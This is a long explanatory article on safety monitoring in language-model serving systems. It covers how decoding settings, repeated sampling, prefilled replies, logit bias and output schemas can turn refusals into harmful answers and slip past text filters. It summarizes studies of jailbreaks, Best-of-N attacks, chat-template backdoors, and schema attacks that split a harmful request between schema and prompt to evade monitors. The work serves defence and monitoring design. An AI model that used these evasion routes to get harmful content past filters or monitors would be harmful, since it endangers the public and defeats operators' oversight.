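# Safety monitoring in language-model serving systems beyond text filters

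## What does a language-model server handle besides text?

A large language model is a program that takes a sequence of tokens (words, word fragments and punctuation marks, each with its own number) and computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. A chatbot or coding assistant runs the model repeatedly, adding one token at a time, until the reply is complete. Companies that offer these services usually guard them with text filters, which are classifiers or rule sets that check the text of a prompt or reply and can block or flag it. Broader safety monitoring also covers the rest of the serving system, which receives and produces more than the text of prompts and replies.

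A gateway and a serving engine handle most of a language-model server's work. The gateway authenticates callers, applies limits and routes requests. Behind it, the serving engine loads the model onto accelerators (GPUs or similar chips), runs it and picks the tokens; vLLM and SGLang are two open-source examples. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* traces a single request through vLLM as the code stood in August 2025. The request contains a prompt, which a text filter reads, and three fields that the filter does not read: a model name, a limit of 50 tokens and a temperature of 0.7.

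### From request to reply

The gateway has the most information about the caller. It receives the API key or login, the network address, the time and the whole request body. The body contains the prompt text and the request settings, which here means everything else the caller sends. A text filter there normally receives only the messages. The settings are plain numbers and strings, so a monitor only has to parse them.

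The server then applies the chat template, a small program that turns the conversation into the exact token sequence the model receives. Chat models continue a sequence like any other language model, so the template has to mark where the operator's instructions, the user's message and the assistant's reply begin. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* shows two models fine-tuned from the same base model that use different markers. A template can also add text. A filter that ran on the caller's messages has not checked the final prompt.

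The tokenizer converts text into a list of token numbers. Input can also arrive as tokens or as embeddings (the numerical vectors that represent tokens inside the model), so vLLM labels each input by type. A text filter cannot process tokens or embeddings directly.

The engine then gives the request an ID, an arrival time and a priority, and puts it in a queue. At each step, a scheduler picks which requests to run, and the engine joins them into one long sequence, with masks that stop tokens from different requests from mixing. To save work, the engine keeps intermediate results in blocks of 16 tokens and reuses them when another prompt starts with the same text. An optional "cache salt" restricts that reuse to requests with the same salt. This stage therefore holds queue times, cache hits and data from several callers together, none of which a text filter receives.

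In the forward pass, the model computes activations, which are its internal numerical states. A small classifier called an activation probe can take these as input. From the activations at the last position, the model computes logits, one raw score for each possible next token. The next token has not been chosen at this stage, so a text filter has no new text to check.

The engine applies the request's settings to the logits before it picks a token. If the caller supplies an output schema (a formal description of the reply's required structure, such as a JSON Schema or grammar), the engine sets the logit of every forbidden token to minus infinity. The sampler then applies the other settings in the order that vLLM documents: a list of allowed tokens, banned words, minimum length, logit bias, repetition penalties, temperature, and the min-p, top-k and top-p cut-offs. Finally, it draws a token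 at random from those that remain.

Some interfaces return log probabilities, the logarithms of the token probabilities, along with the reply. By default, vLLM computes them before any of the sampler's steps, so they show the model's probabilities before a bias or temperature changes them. If a reply contains many tokens with very low log probabilities, the settings probably caused the sampler to choose them. The log probabilities do reflect the schema's mask, because the engine applies it before the logits reach the sampler.

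A detokenizer turns the chosen tokens back into text, dropping control tokens by default. If a stop string appears, the engine cuts the reply just before it. A final output filter therefore reads trimmed text, which can be shorter than what the model generated. The server then attaches a finish reason, token counts and any log probabilities the caller asked for, and sends the reply. An invocation log records one model call, with or without its prompt and reply, and can include all of this information. If the log keeps only the text, the settings that shaped the reply can't be recovered later.

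### How the next token gets chosen

Decoding settings are the request settings, or the server's defaults, that govern the choice of the next token. Temperature, written *T*, enters through the softmax function, which turns the logits *z* into probabilities *p*:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If three tokens have logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at *T* = 1 are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At *T* = 0.5 the first rises to 87% and the last falls below 2%, while at *T* = 2 the last rises to almost 19%. At a temperature of zero, vLLM skips random sampling and picks the token with the highest logit, a method called greedy sampling.

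Top-k and top-p remove unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k keeps the set *S* of the *k* most probable tokens. Top-p fills *S* from the most probable token downwards and stops as soon as

$$\sum_{i \in S} p_i \ge p$$

In both cases the sampler rescales what remains, so that the probabilities again add up to one:

$$p'_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j \in S} p_j} \quad \text{for } i \in S, \qquad p'_i = 0 \quad \text{otherwise}$$

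Google Cloud gives the example of tokens A, B and C with probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With top-p at 0.5, the sampler picks A or B and never C.

Changing these settings can be enough to turn a refusal into an answer, but a text filter cannot determine from a reply whether it was the model's most likely reply or one it would produce once in a hundred tries. The defaults and ranges below for the other common settings come from vLLM; hosted services often set their own.

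| Setting | What it does | Default and range in vLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Logit bias | Adds a chosen number to the logits of chosen tokens. | None; −100 to 100 |
| Length limits | End the reply after a maximum number of tokens, or forbid an ending before a minimum. | Maximum 16, minimum 0 |
| Stop sequences | End the reply when a chosen string or token appears. | None |
| Seed | Fixes the random numbers behind the draw, so that a repeated request can follow the same course. | None |
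| Prefilled reply | Supplies the opening words of the model's own answer, which the model then continues. | Part of the conversation, not a sampling setting |
| Output schema | Forces the reply into a prescribed format. | None |
| Min-p | Drops tokens whose probability is below a chosen fraction of the top token's. | 0 (off); 0 to 1 |
| Log probabilities | Returns the scores of the likeliest tokens with the reply. | None; −1 returns the whole vocabulary |

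Adding a logit bias of *b* to a token multiplies its odds against every unbiased token by *e* to the power *b/T*, where *T* is the temperature. At a temperature of 1, a bias of 5 makes the token about 148 times more likely relative to unbiased tokens, and a bias of 100 in practice forces the model to choose it.

### What text filters catch and miss

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get round a model's training to refuse harmful requests. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, write the usual defence as

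Filter(LLM(Filter(P)))

where P is the prompt. The inner filter passes P on unchanged or replaces it with a refusal, and the outer filter does the same to the model's reply. A jailbreak succeeds only if it passes both and still yields a harmful answer. Commercial services follow this pattern; in Azure OpenAI, for instance, Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* has classification models on both the prompt and the completion.

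Most filters of this kind are inline monitors. Generation or delivery waits for them to finish, so they can stop a reply. An asynchronous monitor works on a copy and doesn't delay generation or delivery. According to *Exstill* (2026), OpenAI sometimes runs its slower reasoning-based classifier asynchronously.

Xin and colleagues tested how many published jailbreaks still work when filters are in place, because most earlier work had attacked models without filters. They merged five benchmarks into 417 harmful prompts in 10 categories and paired each prompt with a harmless one on the same topic. They ran ten attack methods against seven models, five open-weight (anyone can download the files) and two from OpenAI's GPT-4 family. They passed the prompts and replies through six filters, and GPT-4 judged which replies were harmful.

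The better filters worked well. An attack method named Adaptive had a 97% success rate against an unfiltered GPT-4 Turbo, meaning that 97% of the harmful requests got a harmful answer. OpenAI's moderation service, Meta's LlamaGuard and OpenAI's reasoning model o3, used as a filter, each flagged every one of those attempts. Attacks that disguise the request were better at evading the filters. CodeChameleon, which rewrites the request as a programming task, worked on GPT-4o 71% of the time, and the moderation service flagged only 10% of its prompts. The service caught many of the attempts it had missed by also checking the replies, 59% of which it flagged, but 41% of attempts still passed both checks. LlamaGuard let through 13% and o3 let through 2%.

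These pass rates overstate the danger because they count every unflagged harmful prompt, including those the model refused or answered uselessly. DeepInception, an attack built on nested fiction, passed the moderation service in 26% of attempts on GPT-4o but succeeded only 5% of the time without any filter.

The harmless prompts complicate the picture in the other direction. On plain prompts with no jailbreak, the filters compared as follows:

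| Filter | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard | 96% | 6% |
| OpenAI moderation service | 77% | 5% |
| o3 | 99% | 14% |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% |

Xin and colleagues count PromptGuard among the filters that stop most attacks at the input. But a filter that flags everything also stops every attack, so PromptGuard's near-zero pass rates in this study don't show that it can tell attacks from harmless prompts. Its failure may be specific to the set-up. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) used a different set of benign prompts and found false-positive rates of 0.6% for PromptGuard, 2.2% for OpenAI's moderation service and 0.1% for Llama Guard 4. The harmless prompts in the 2025 study were hard ones, such as a request for a tutorial on the history of bomb technology, and a false-positive rate means little without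 a description of the prompts used to measure it.

The general result also holds for more recent models. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) tested 19 attacks and 15 defences, allowing the attacker repeated tries and counting an attack as successful if any try worked. The best single input filter, WildGuard, cut attack success by 80% on average. Two input filters combined with two output filters cut it by 95%. The same four filters cut it by 92% on GPT-5.4-mini and 96% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but wrongly rejected 7 to 8% of 250 borderline benign prompts. A lighter pair of input filters rejected only 1.2% of these prompts and cut attack success by 85 to 90%. In pilot runs on the strongest proprietary models, the attacks almost never succeeded, even without added filters.

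Reading input and output separately also has a weakness, which *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports in Anthropic's own classifiers. Attackers scattered pieces of a request through a long, innocent-looking prompt, or had the model answer in agreed code words that looked harmless without the question. Anthropic responded with a classifier that reads the reply together with its prompt while the model is still writing. Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the older design and 2 in 226,000 to the new one. The new rate is about half the old one, although two vulnerabilities are few to calculate a rate from. A later version, which adds activation probes, flagged 0.05% of production traffic.

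In the studies by Xin and colleagues and by Luo and Han, every attack arrives as prompt text, where a text filter has the best chance of catching it. Neither study tested attacks in which a caller changes the sampling, supplies a schema or sends a logit bias. However, one of the ten attacks in the 2025 study, Adaptive, does depend on a request setting, because it uses the log probabilities that the server returns to refine its prompt. Repeated, slightly altered prompts that all request log probabilities would reveal this attack regardless of their wording.

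### Whom a monitor has to watch

The filter studies deal with one kind of adversary, the caller who writes the harmful prompt. That caller's behavior is visible in the prompts, request settings and account history.

Someone who steals an API key to get free computing can send ordinary prompts, so a text filter may not detect the theft. Signs of it appear in the access records, which may show an unfamiliar network address, a jump in volume, or settings the account has never used before. The response also differs, because the operator needs to revoke the key but keep the customer.

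Whoever supplied the model files can do harm without sending a request. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) altered only the chat template bundled with a downloadable model. When the user's message contained a trigger phrase, the template silently inserted an instruction ahead of the operator's own. Across eighteen models, factual accuracy fell from 90% to 15% on average when the trigger was present, and showed no measurable change when it was absent. An input filter that checks the user's message cannot catch the inserted text, because the template adds it afterwards, but a filter on the finished prompt could at least check it. Weights can also hide a trigger, and *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) points out that testing a model from the outside reveals the trigger only if a test prompt happens to contain it.

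The operator can also open a gap by accident. Hugging Face's text-generation pipeline treats a conversation that ends with an assistant message as a prefilled reply and continues it automatically. An operator who forwards callers' message lists without checking the roles therefore allows prefilling, perhaps without meaning to. Similarly, Microsoft's filter does not apply to prompts and completions that audio models such as Whisper process, so an operator who adds speech to a filtered text service can add an unfiltered channel without realizing it.

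## How can decoding settings change whether a model refuses?

A language model refuses a request by generating tokens, as it does for any other response, not through a separate mechanism. A refusal usually starts when the sampler picks an opening such as "Sorry" over one that begins an answer. Safety training makes refusals far more probable after a harmful request, but it seldom reduces the probability of openings that begin an answer to zero. The decoding settings and the number of times the caller tries affect how often the sampler still picks one of these.

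### A worked example with two tokens

Suppose that only two tokens can open the reply to a harmful request. The refusing token has a logit of 5 and the complying token has a logit of 1.5. Under the softmax function, the complying token's probability depends only on the gap of 3.5 and the temperature *T*:

$$p_{\text{comply}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{3.5/T}}$$

At a temperature of 1 this is 2.9%, and at 2 it is 14.8%. At 0 the sampler always picks the refusing token.

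At *T* = 1, the refusing token has a probability of 97.1%. This exceeds the top-p cut-off of 0.95, so the sampler discards the complying token and the model always refuses. At *T* = 2, the refusing token's probability is only 85.2%, so the sampler keeps both tokens and the model can comply. Top-k keeps a fixed number of tokens regardless of their probabilities, so a top-k of 2 keeps the complying token at either temperature.

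The chance of at least one complying opening in *N* independent draws is

$$1 - (1 - p_{\text{comply}})^N$$

At a temperature of 1 with no top-p, a caller who samples a hundred responses has a 95% chance of getting at least one that isn't a refusal, but a top-p of 0.95 reduces that chance to zero, however many times the caller tries.

Raising the temperature makes the less likely outcome more common, so it can also make a model refuse more often. If a jailbreak prompt reverses the two logits, the complying token starts with a probability of 97.1%, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 85.2%.

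A real reply can open in many ways, and its first token doesn't determine the rest. Models sometimes refuse and then comply a few sentences later, or comply and then refuse. But the arithmetic explains most of the experimental results, including some that seem to contradict each other.

### Settings outside the tested default

In *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (2023), Huang, Gupta and colleagues varied decoding settings to get harmful answers from models, and found that success rates differed between settings. They suggested that safety training may overfit to the default settings, so that models refuse less reliably under other settings.

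They worked from sampled replies, which can easily miss a rare harmful one. Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, searched for such replies systematically. For a given model, prompt and set of decoding settings, they asked whether a harmful reply *r* of *n* tokens exists such that

$$\Pr(r) \ge \varepsilon \cdot L_n$$

where *L<sub>n</sub>* is the average probability of the first *n* tokens of an ordinary reply. With their usual ε of 0.0001, a harmful reply counts if it is at least a ten-thousandth as probable as a typical reply of the same length. Their program first samples ten replies in the normal way. If none is harmful, it explores the tree of possible continuations for up to ten minutes, while a judge model scores the partial replies to show which branches look promising.

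The experiment covered 128 harmful prompts and eight open-weight models. At each model's default settings, the search found a harmful reply for 95% of prompts on Vicuna 1.5, 34% on Gemma 3 4B, 24% on Llama 3.1 8B and 7% on Llama 2. On Llama 3.1 8B, plain sampling with the same token budget found one for 12% of prompts, half as many as the search.

Switching Llama 3.1 8B from top-p to top-k sampling made a search for harmful replies succeed far more often. The model's default is a top-p of 0.9 at a temperature of 0.6. With top-k, the search succeeded on more than 90% of prompts, whether *k* was 5, 10 or 20. The difference arises because top-p discards nearly all other tokens when a model is confident in its refusal, while top-k always keeps *k* candidates, however improbable they are. For 30 of the 128 prompts, the search found no harmful reply at the default settings but found one under every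 alternative tested.

Lin and colleagues take those 30 prompts as support for the overfitting hypothesis. The evidence is suggestive, but the search at default settings ran out of time on 70% of all prompts for this model, so some of the 30 may have harmful replies at the default too. The 90% figure is the share of prompts for which an extensive search can find at least one harmful reply, not the share of calls that return one. The researchers describe their threshold as a jailbreak that may appear once in 10,000 generations. That seems too strong, because any particular long reply is one of a great many possible wordings and is itself rare. An ordinary caller who switches from top-p to top-k would still mostly get refusals.

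A model can learn to refuse under non-default settings too. Lin and colleagues also tested a model that had gone through latent adversarial training, which teaches a model to behave safely while something disturbs its internal states. The search found no harmful replies at the default settings and found them for only 2.3% of prompts with a top-k of 5.

### Repeated sampling

Most published jailbreak methods focus almost entirely on the prompt and then judge a single reply. In *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) combined prompt search with repeated sampling. They ran five attack algorithms against four open-weight models on 100 harmful requests, sampling many replies at temperature 0.7. One step of prompt optimization used as much computation as 35 to 392 extra replies, depending on the algorithm. Shifting computation from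 optimization to sampling raised attack success by up to 37 percentage points for the same total computation.

The results for one of the algorithms, after 250 steps of optimization, show how much a single reply can conceal:

| Model | Success with one reply | Success with 50 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 20% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 79% |
| Llama 3 8B with Circuit Breakers, a defence built into the model | 2% | 11% |
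| Llama 2 7B, trained to recover after a complying start | 4% | 52% |

Gemma looks safer than Llama 3.1 when each model gives one reply per prompt, but less safe when each gives 50. An operator who used a single-reply benchmark to choose between them would therefore pick the wrong model for a service that lets callers retry.

A caller doesn't need to alter the prompt to get a harmful answer. Beyer and colleagues sent Llama 3.1 8B 100 requests with no attack text, and it gave a harmful answer to 46% of them within 50 tries and 65% within 1,000. Lin and colleagues found a much lower rate, 12%, with plain sampling on the same model. The two studies used different prompts and judges, but they also used different settings. Beyer and colleagues sampled without a top-p cut-off, so the model could still choose improbable tokens.

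*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that repeats a request with random changes to its capitals and letters until one version works. With up to 10,000 versions of each of 159 requests, the attack succeeded on 89% of the requests with GPT-4o and 78% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At 500 tries, the altered prompts succeeded between 3.5 and 22 times as often as unaltered repeats on three leading models of the time. However, when the researchers sent a successful text prompt again at a temperature of 1, it produced a harmful answer only about 30% of the time.

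A defender can't use an average success rate alone to predict how fast success grows with the number of attempts. If one harmful prompt succeeds in 10% of tries and another in 0.1%, the average is about 5%. A prompt with a constant 5% rate would almost certainly succeed within 200 tries, but the success rate over these two prompts would be only 59%, because the harder one has an 18% chance of succeeding by then. So the forecast depends on how many very hard prompts the test contains.

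Hughes and colleagues fitted a power law to their results, in which *ASR* is the attack success rate and *a* and *b* are constants for each model:

$$-\log(\text{ASR}) = a N^{-b}$$

Forecasts based on the first 1,000 attempts missed the text-attack success rate at 10,000 attempts by an average of 4.4 percentage points. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) assumes that the success rates of individual prompts follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. It derives a related law in which, for large *N*, the share of prompts on which all *N* attempts fail shrinks in proportion to *N* raised to a fixed negative power.

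Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the fixed power. In his model, an unsafe reply has to get past two barriers, α and η, and its probability *p* falls as either one rises:

$$\ln p = -\left(\alpha + \frac{\eta}{T}\right)$$

Biroli caps *p* at 1. The first barrier, α, depends on the prompt but not on the temperature. The second, η, differs between variations of the prompt and matters less as the temperature rises. For a given model, five numbers describe how the two barriers are distributed across prompts. Biroli fitted these numbers on open-weight models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, mostly by adding random noise to the prompts' embeddings.

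In his data the exponent rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at several hundred, with no sign of settling. He then used fits on up to 100 variations to predict how many prompts would still resist after as many as 10,000. His predictions were off by a factor of about 1.2 on two Qwen models, compared with about 1.7 and 1.9 for the Beta distribution.

The curves are more reliable than the absolute rates. Biroli had people check 500 replies without seeing the automatic labels. Only 14% of the replies that his main judge model, Granite Guardian, had flagged on one of the Qwen models were harmful, compared with 79% of those flagged by a stricter judge. The growth law predicted well under either judge, but the main judge's success rates count many harmless replies as successes. Someone setting a limit on attempts per account can use a small trial to forecast the effect of allowing more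 attempts, provided that the judge is strict.

### Why the temperature results disagree

Hughes and colleagues expected temperature to affect Best-of-N because the attack depends on randomness. Lowering it from 1 to 0 reduced success on text by only 0.7 percentage points for Claude 3 Opus, but by 27.7 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Random changes to the prompt supplied most of the variety that a higher temperature would have provided. With unaltered prompts at a temperature of 0, making up to 500 attempts barely improved success.

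Two later studies also found modest effects. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, ran four attacks against five models. Moving the target model's temperature from 0 to 1 changed attack success by at most 18 percentage points, with no consistent direction. However, a 70-billion-parameter model became slightly easier to attack when they raised the temperature while searching for prompts. The judge's temperature had a much larger effect. For one attack, the share of prompts that the judge labeled harmful ten times in a row fell from 86% to 32% when its temperature went from 0 to 1. Some published differences between attacks may therefore come from noisy judges. Some of the study's comparisons use as few as ten prompts, so one changed verdict can change the result by ten percentage points.

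*Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026) reports even smaller changes on 989 prompts about financial misconduct. Across nine open models, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 changed attack success by between −2.5 and +3.4 points, with slight increases for most models and a decrease for one. These attacks already succeeded 53 to 92% of the time at a temperature of 0, which left limited room for an increase. For one model, five rounds of conversation at a temperature of 0 raised attack success from 53% to 96%, while a higher temperature added only 0.6 points.

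In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to four models at four temperatures, with five seeds each. Depending on the model, 18 to 28% of the requests did not get the same label (refusal, partial answer or full answer) in every run. The share of requests whose label varied between seeds rose with temperature, from 8% at 0 to 19% at 1. Yet full answers were least common at a temperature of 1, at 3.0%, which Larsen suggests may be because the replies there were less coherent and so less useful. Part of the instability comes from the judge, which sometimes gave identical replies different labels.

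These findings are largely compatible because the effect of a higher temperature depends on whether the model was already likely to refuse. With a plain request that the model normally refuses, a higher temperature makes complying tokens more likely to be sampled. With a strong jailbreak, compliance may already be the most likely outcome, and a higher temperature then leads to some refusals, as in the reversed two-token example. Hughes and colleagues saw the underlying pattern when they repeatedly sent previously successful prompts at a temperature of 0, and most either worked consistently or failed consistently. A set of attacks that mixes both kinds of prompt can show little change on average.

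The number of replies also matters, because Larsen's 3.0% is a rate per reply and an attacker who retries needs only one success. Of the 3,504 combinations of prompt and model in his experiment, 454 produced a full answer at least once in 20 tries. For those 454, the median expected number of queries before the first full answer was two. The other 87% produced none in 20 tries.

Differences between models can be just as important. In Biroli's formula, the average success rate over many variations of a prompt is

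$$\bar{p} = e^{-\alpha} \cdot \frac{\beta T}{1 + \beta T}$$

where 1/β is the average height of the temperature-dependent barrier. With each model's typical fitted values, halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 cuts the success of a single try by about 22% for Gemma 2 9B and 47% for Llama 3.1 8B. Gemma's resistance comes mostly from the barrier that temperature doesn't affect. The formula breaks down at the extremes, however. It gives a success rate of zero at a temperature of 0, where Best-of-N still works, and it takes no account of text that falls apart at high temperatures.

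Beyer and colleagues measured that upper limit. With 1,000 replies to each plain request on Llama 3.1 8B, success peaked near a temperature of 1 and then dropped sharply as the text became incoherent. A test's result can therefore depend on the range of temperatures it covers. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports that attack success on one benchmark rose markedly above a temperature of 0.8, so a test that stopped at 0.7 would have missed most of the increase. It also reports milder increases with top-p and top-k. The mild effect of top-k is consistent with Lin and colleagues' findings, because they searched for the improbable replies that top-k allows but ordinary sampling seldom produces.

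All of this evidence comes from open-weight models with up to 72 billion parameters and from commercial models released in 2024. In Luo and Han's pilot runs, prompt attacks almost never worked on the strongest proprietary models of 2026, but those runs did not vary the decoding settings.

### What text filters still catch

Changing the temperature weakens the model's own refusal, but it doesn't change the words of the request or make a harmful reply look harmless. Text filters' inability to read decoding settings therefore only partly explains why attacks that use those settings get past them.

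An input filter classifies a prompt the same way whatever the decoding settings. A caller who relies on settings alone also sends the harmful request undisguised, so it is easier to detect than most jailbreaks. In tests by Xin and colleagues, LlamaGuard and OpenAI's moderation service caught most such requests. The settings matter for the requests that the filter misses, where the operator was relying on the model to refuse.

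An output filter can then catch the reply. The same study gives a rough idea of how often. Four of its attacks succeeded at least 94% of the time on Mistral-7B, so nearly every reply to them was harmful. Given only those replies, OpenAI's moderation service flagged between 34% and 94%, LlamaGuard between 69% and 99%, and o3 between 86% and 99%. No comparable test exists here for replies obtained through decoding settings, but those replies answer a plain question in plain language, so there is little reason to expect them to be harder to recognize.

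Repeated sampling weakens this protection too. In the two-token example, an output filter that catches 95% of harmful replies lowers the chance that at least one gets through in a hundred draws from 95% to about 14%. Over a thousand draws, that chance rises to 77%. This assumes that the filter's misses are independent, whereas a real filter probably misses the same kinds of reply repeatedly. But the thousand draws would also trigger about 28 blocks on a single request, which would be a clear warning to an operator who counts blocks per request.

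This protection is absent if nobody runs an output filter. People who host an open-weight model themselves have a filter only if they add one, and some commercial services make theirs optional. Hughes and colleagues switched off the optional safety filter in Google's Gemini interface, reasoning that an attacker would do the same, so their Gemini results measure the model without that filter. Forced output formats are another problem because they can change what the model produces and how easily a filter can read it.

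Many services stream a reply to the user as the model writes it, so a filter that waits for the complete text finishes its check after the user has read the answer. Checking the unfinished text at intervals is faster, but *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) points out that a conventional filter has to process the output again at each check. The paper instead proposes a monitor that runs alongside the model and can stop a reply midway. Its training data are 29,000 pairs of prompts and replies, with labels on individual tokens so that it can learn to judge incomplete text.

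Even a monitor of this kind lets some text through. In most of its tests, *Predict, Don't React* (2026) counts a reply as unsafe only after two unsafe predictions in a row. This rule prevents one stray prediction from ending a reply but delays the stop by at least one token. The evaluation also compares the monitor's decision time with the model's time per token. If the monitor is slower, the service must either hold text back or deliver unchecked tokens. The monitor also has to keep checking until the reply ends, since a reply that opens with a refusal can still turn into an answer.

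The remaining gap is in the safety tests that operators use to judge how much the filters still have to catch. A test with one reply per prompt at the default settings can make an output filter look almost unnecessary. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen found that a single reply matched the majority verdict of all 20 replies 92.5% of the time. He recommends one reply per prompt at a temperature of 0, at least three at low temperatures and ten when a test mixes temperatures. Those numbers are enough to estimate the usual verdict, but detecting rare harmful replies takes many more, as the results with 50 replies show.

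A default test fixes the system prompt as well as the decoding settings. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, kept the temperature at 0 and reused the same jailbreak prompts, but gave the model ordinary system prompts that described a personality. One attack's success on Llama 2 7B rose from 2% to 58%, while another attack's success on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 54% to as little as 2%. When they varied the temperature separately, the shifts persisted but followed different patterns for different attacks. A safety result for a deployed model therefore applies to the combination of system prompt and settings that was tested, and a caller who changes either one may get a different refusal rate.

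## Why must output formats be inspected together with the prompt?

Temperature and top-p affect how likely a refusal is, but an output schema can make refusal impossible, because whoever supplies the schema decides which tokens the model may use. Most callers send a schema for ordinary reasons, such as ensuring that a program reading the reply finds a date in the date field and a number in the price field. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) compared replies to the same prompts with and without an enforced format and found that enforcement matched or improved performance, with gains of up to 17.4%. Operators are therefore unlikely to disable schemas, so a monitor has to work with them enabled.

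### How a schema controls the reply

The technique behind schemas is constrained decoding. The engine first compiles the schema into a grammar, which is a set of rules that define every permitted reply. As the model writes, the engine tracks its progress through those rules and computes a mask, which marks each token in the vocabulary as allowed or forbidden. *From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks* (2026) gives the formal rule. An ordinary token *v* is allowed at step *t* only if

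$$\exists y: \; x_{<t}\, v\, y \in L(G)$$

where *x<sub><t</sub>* is the text so far, *y* is any continuation and *L(G)* is the set of complete texts that the grammar permits. In other words, a token may come next only if the reply could still turn out valid. The token that ends the reply has a stricter condition, since the text so far must already be complete.

The engine then sets the logits of the forbidden tokens to minus infinity, which gives them zero probability and leaves all the probability to the allowed tokens. This takes very little time. *XGrammar* (2024), which describes a widely used grammar engine, reports less than 40 microseconds per token for JSON schemas.

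Suppose that a weather app asks a model to label a photo. Its schema has one field, "weather", and four permitted words: sunny, cloudy, rainy and snowy. If the engine fixes the spacing and each word is a single token, the reply develops as follows:

| Text so far | What the mask allows next | Choices |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The opening brace, field name and quotation marks, in a fixed order | 1 at each step |
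| `{"weather": "` | sunny, cloudy, rainy or snowy | 4 |
| `{"weather": "rainy` | The closing quotation mark and brace | 1 at each step |
| `{"weather": "rainy"}` | The end-of-reply token | 1 |

The model makes one decision in the whole reply. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) measures this freedom in "free bits":

$$\text{free bits} = \sum_t \log_2 |M_t|$$

where |*M<sub>t</sub>*| is the number of tokens that the mask allows at step *t*. The weather reply has log<sub>2</sub> 4 = 2 free bits. If the app permitted only "sunny", the reply would have none, and the caller would have written all of it. The text would still arrive as the model's reply, and if the schema had further fields, the model would continue from it as if from its own words.

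The schema also doesn't allow the model to answer "I can't tell from this photo". The model can't stop early either, because the mask blocks the end-of-reply token until the closing brace. The developer can solve this by adding "unknown" to the list.

Even then, the model may not use the option. In *Repair, Not Improvement*, Lee (2026) had three small models choose from ten tools or answer "None", with 200 test items on which no tool was suitable. Compared with free generation, the constrained format lowered the share of correct "None" answers in four of six combinations of model and language, by up to 29.5 percentage points, and clearly raised it in none. The list of answers was not always the cause. For the smallest model in Korean, limiting the answer to one line lowered the share by 20 points, and adding the list recovered almost all of that loss. The largest model had only 4 billion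 parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

A mask can also reverse a refusal. In the earlier two-token example, the refusing token had a probability of 97.1% at temperature 1, and a top-p of 0.95 made the refusal certain. If a schema forbids the refusing token, only the complying token is left, so the model complies at any top-p.

In this example the mask removes 97.1% of the model's probability. The log probabilities that vLLM returns don't show this, because they already reflect the mask. A monitor inside the engine could measure it by adding up the probabilities of the forbidden tokens before the mask is applied. Lee found that this total predicted the damage to an answer only when it exceeded about 48%. A high value does not prove harm, because a model that would have opened with "Here is the JSON you asked for" also loses most of its probability. The share of probability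 that the model had placed on refusals is likely to be more informative.

### Auditing the schema and the prompt

*When Grammar Guides the Attack* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) borrows two terms from networking. The data plane is the prompt and the reply, and the control plane is the set of formatting constraints, such as a schema, that shape the reply. Text filters normally cover only the data plane, so the researchers tested sending harmful requests through the control plane. In the schema-only attack, they put the harmful content in the schema and sent a harmless prompt. In the divided attack, they split the harmful content between the schema and the prompt so that neither part looked harmful alone.

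JBShield, a prompt filter that checks a model's internal states as it processes the prompt, cut the success rate of five published prompt attacks to below 1% on Llama 3.1 8B. But the schema-only attack, which delivered the same requests through a schema, succeeded equally often with and without the filter.

Auditing the schema worked much better. Across GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash on five sets of harmful requests, running Llama Guard on the schema cut the average attack success rate from 95.8% to 7.9%. The same requests sent openly as prompts succeeded about 21% of the time on average, so with the audit, an attacker would have done better to ask directly.

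The divided attack was far harder to detect. The table gives detection rates on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. The ranges cover several variants of the attack.

| Monitor | Schema-only attack, reading the schema | Divided attack, reading the schema | Divided attack, reading schema and prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 97.7% | 1.5–6.5% | 28.6% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 90.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
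| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 5.3–17.7% | 24.2% |

Llama Guard caught many more attacks when it read the prompt and the output format together, but it still missed about seven in ten. Without an audit, attacks split between the two succeeded on average 94 to 99% of the time on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two large open-weight models.

GPT-4o understood the divided requests well enough to answer 99.8% of them, so it could evidently combine the parts when a prompt told it to. Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that schemas are too complex for language models to audit is therefore an incomplete explanation. A monitor might do better if it first worked out what the two parts ask for together and then judged the result. The researchers did not test such a monitor or any auditor newer than GPT-4o.

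The monitor also needs the rest of the conversation, because the model reads all of it. When the joint audit covered only the current request and the relevant material was spread across the conversation, GPT-4o's detection rate fell to 5.3%. The researchers consider it impractical to audit the full history at every turn. But serving engines already avoid reprocessing text, and a monitor built the same way could avoid much of that work.

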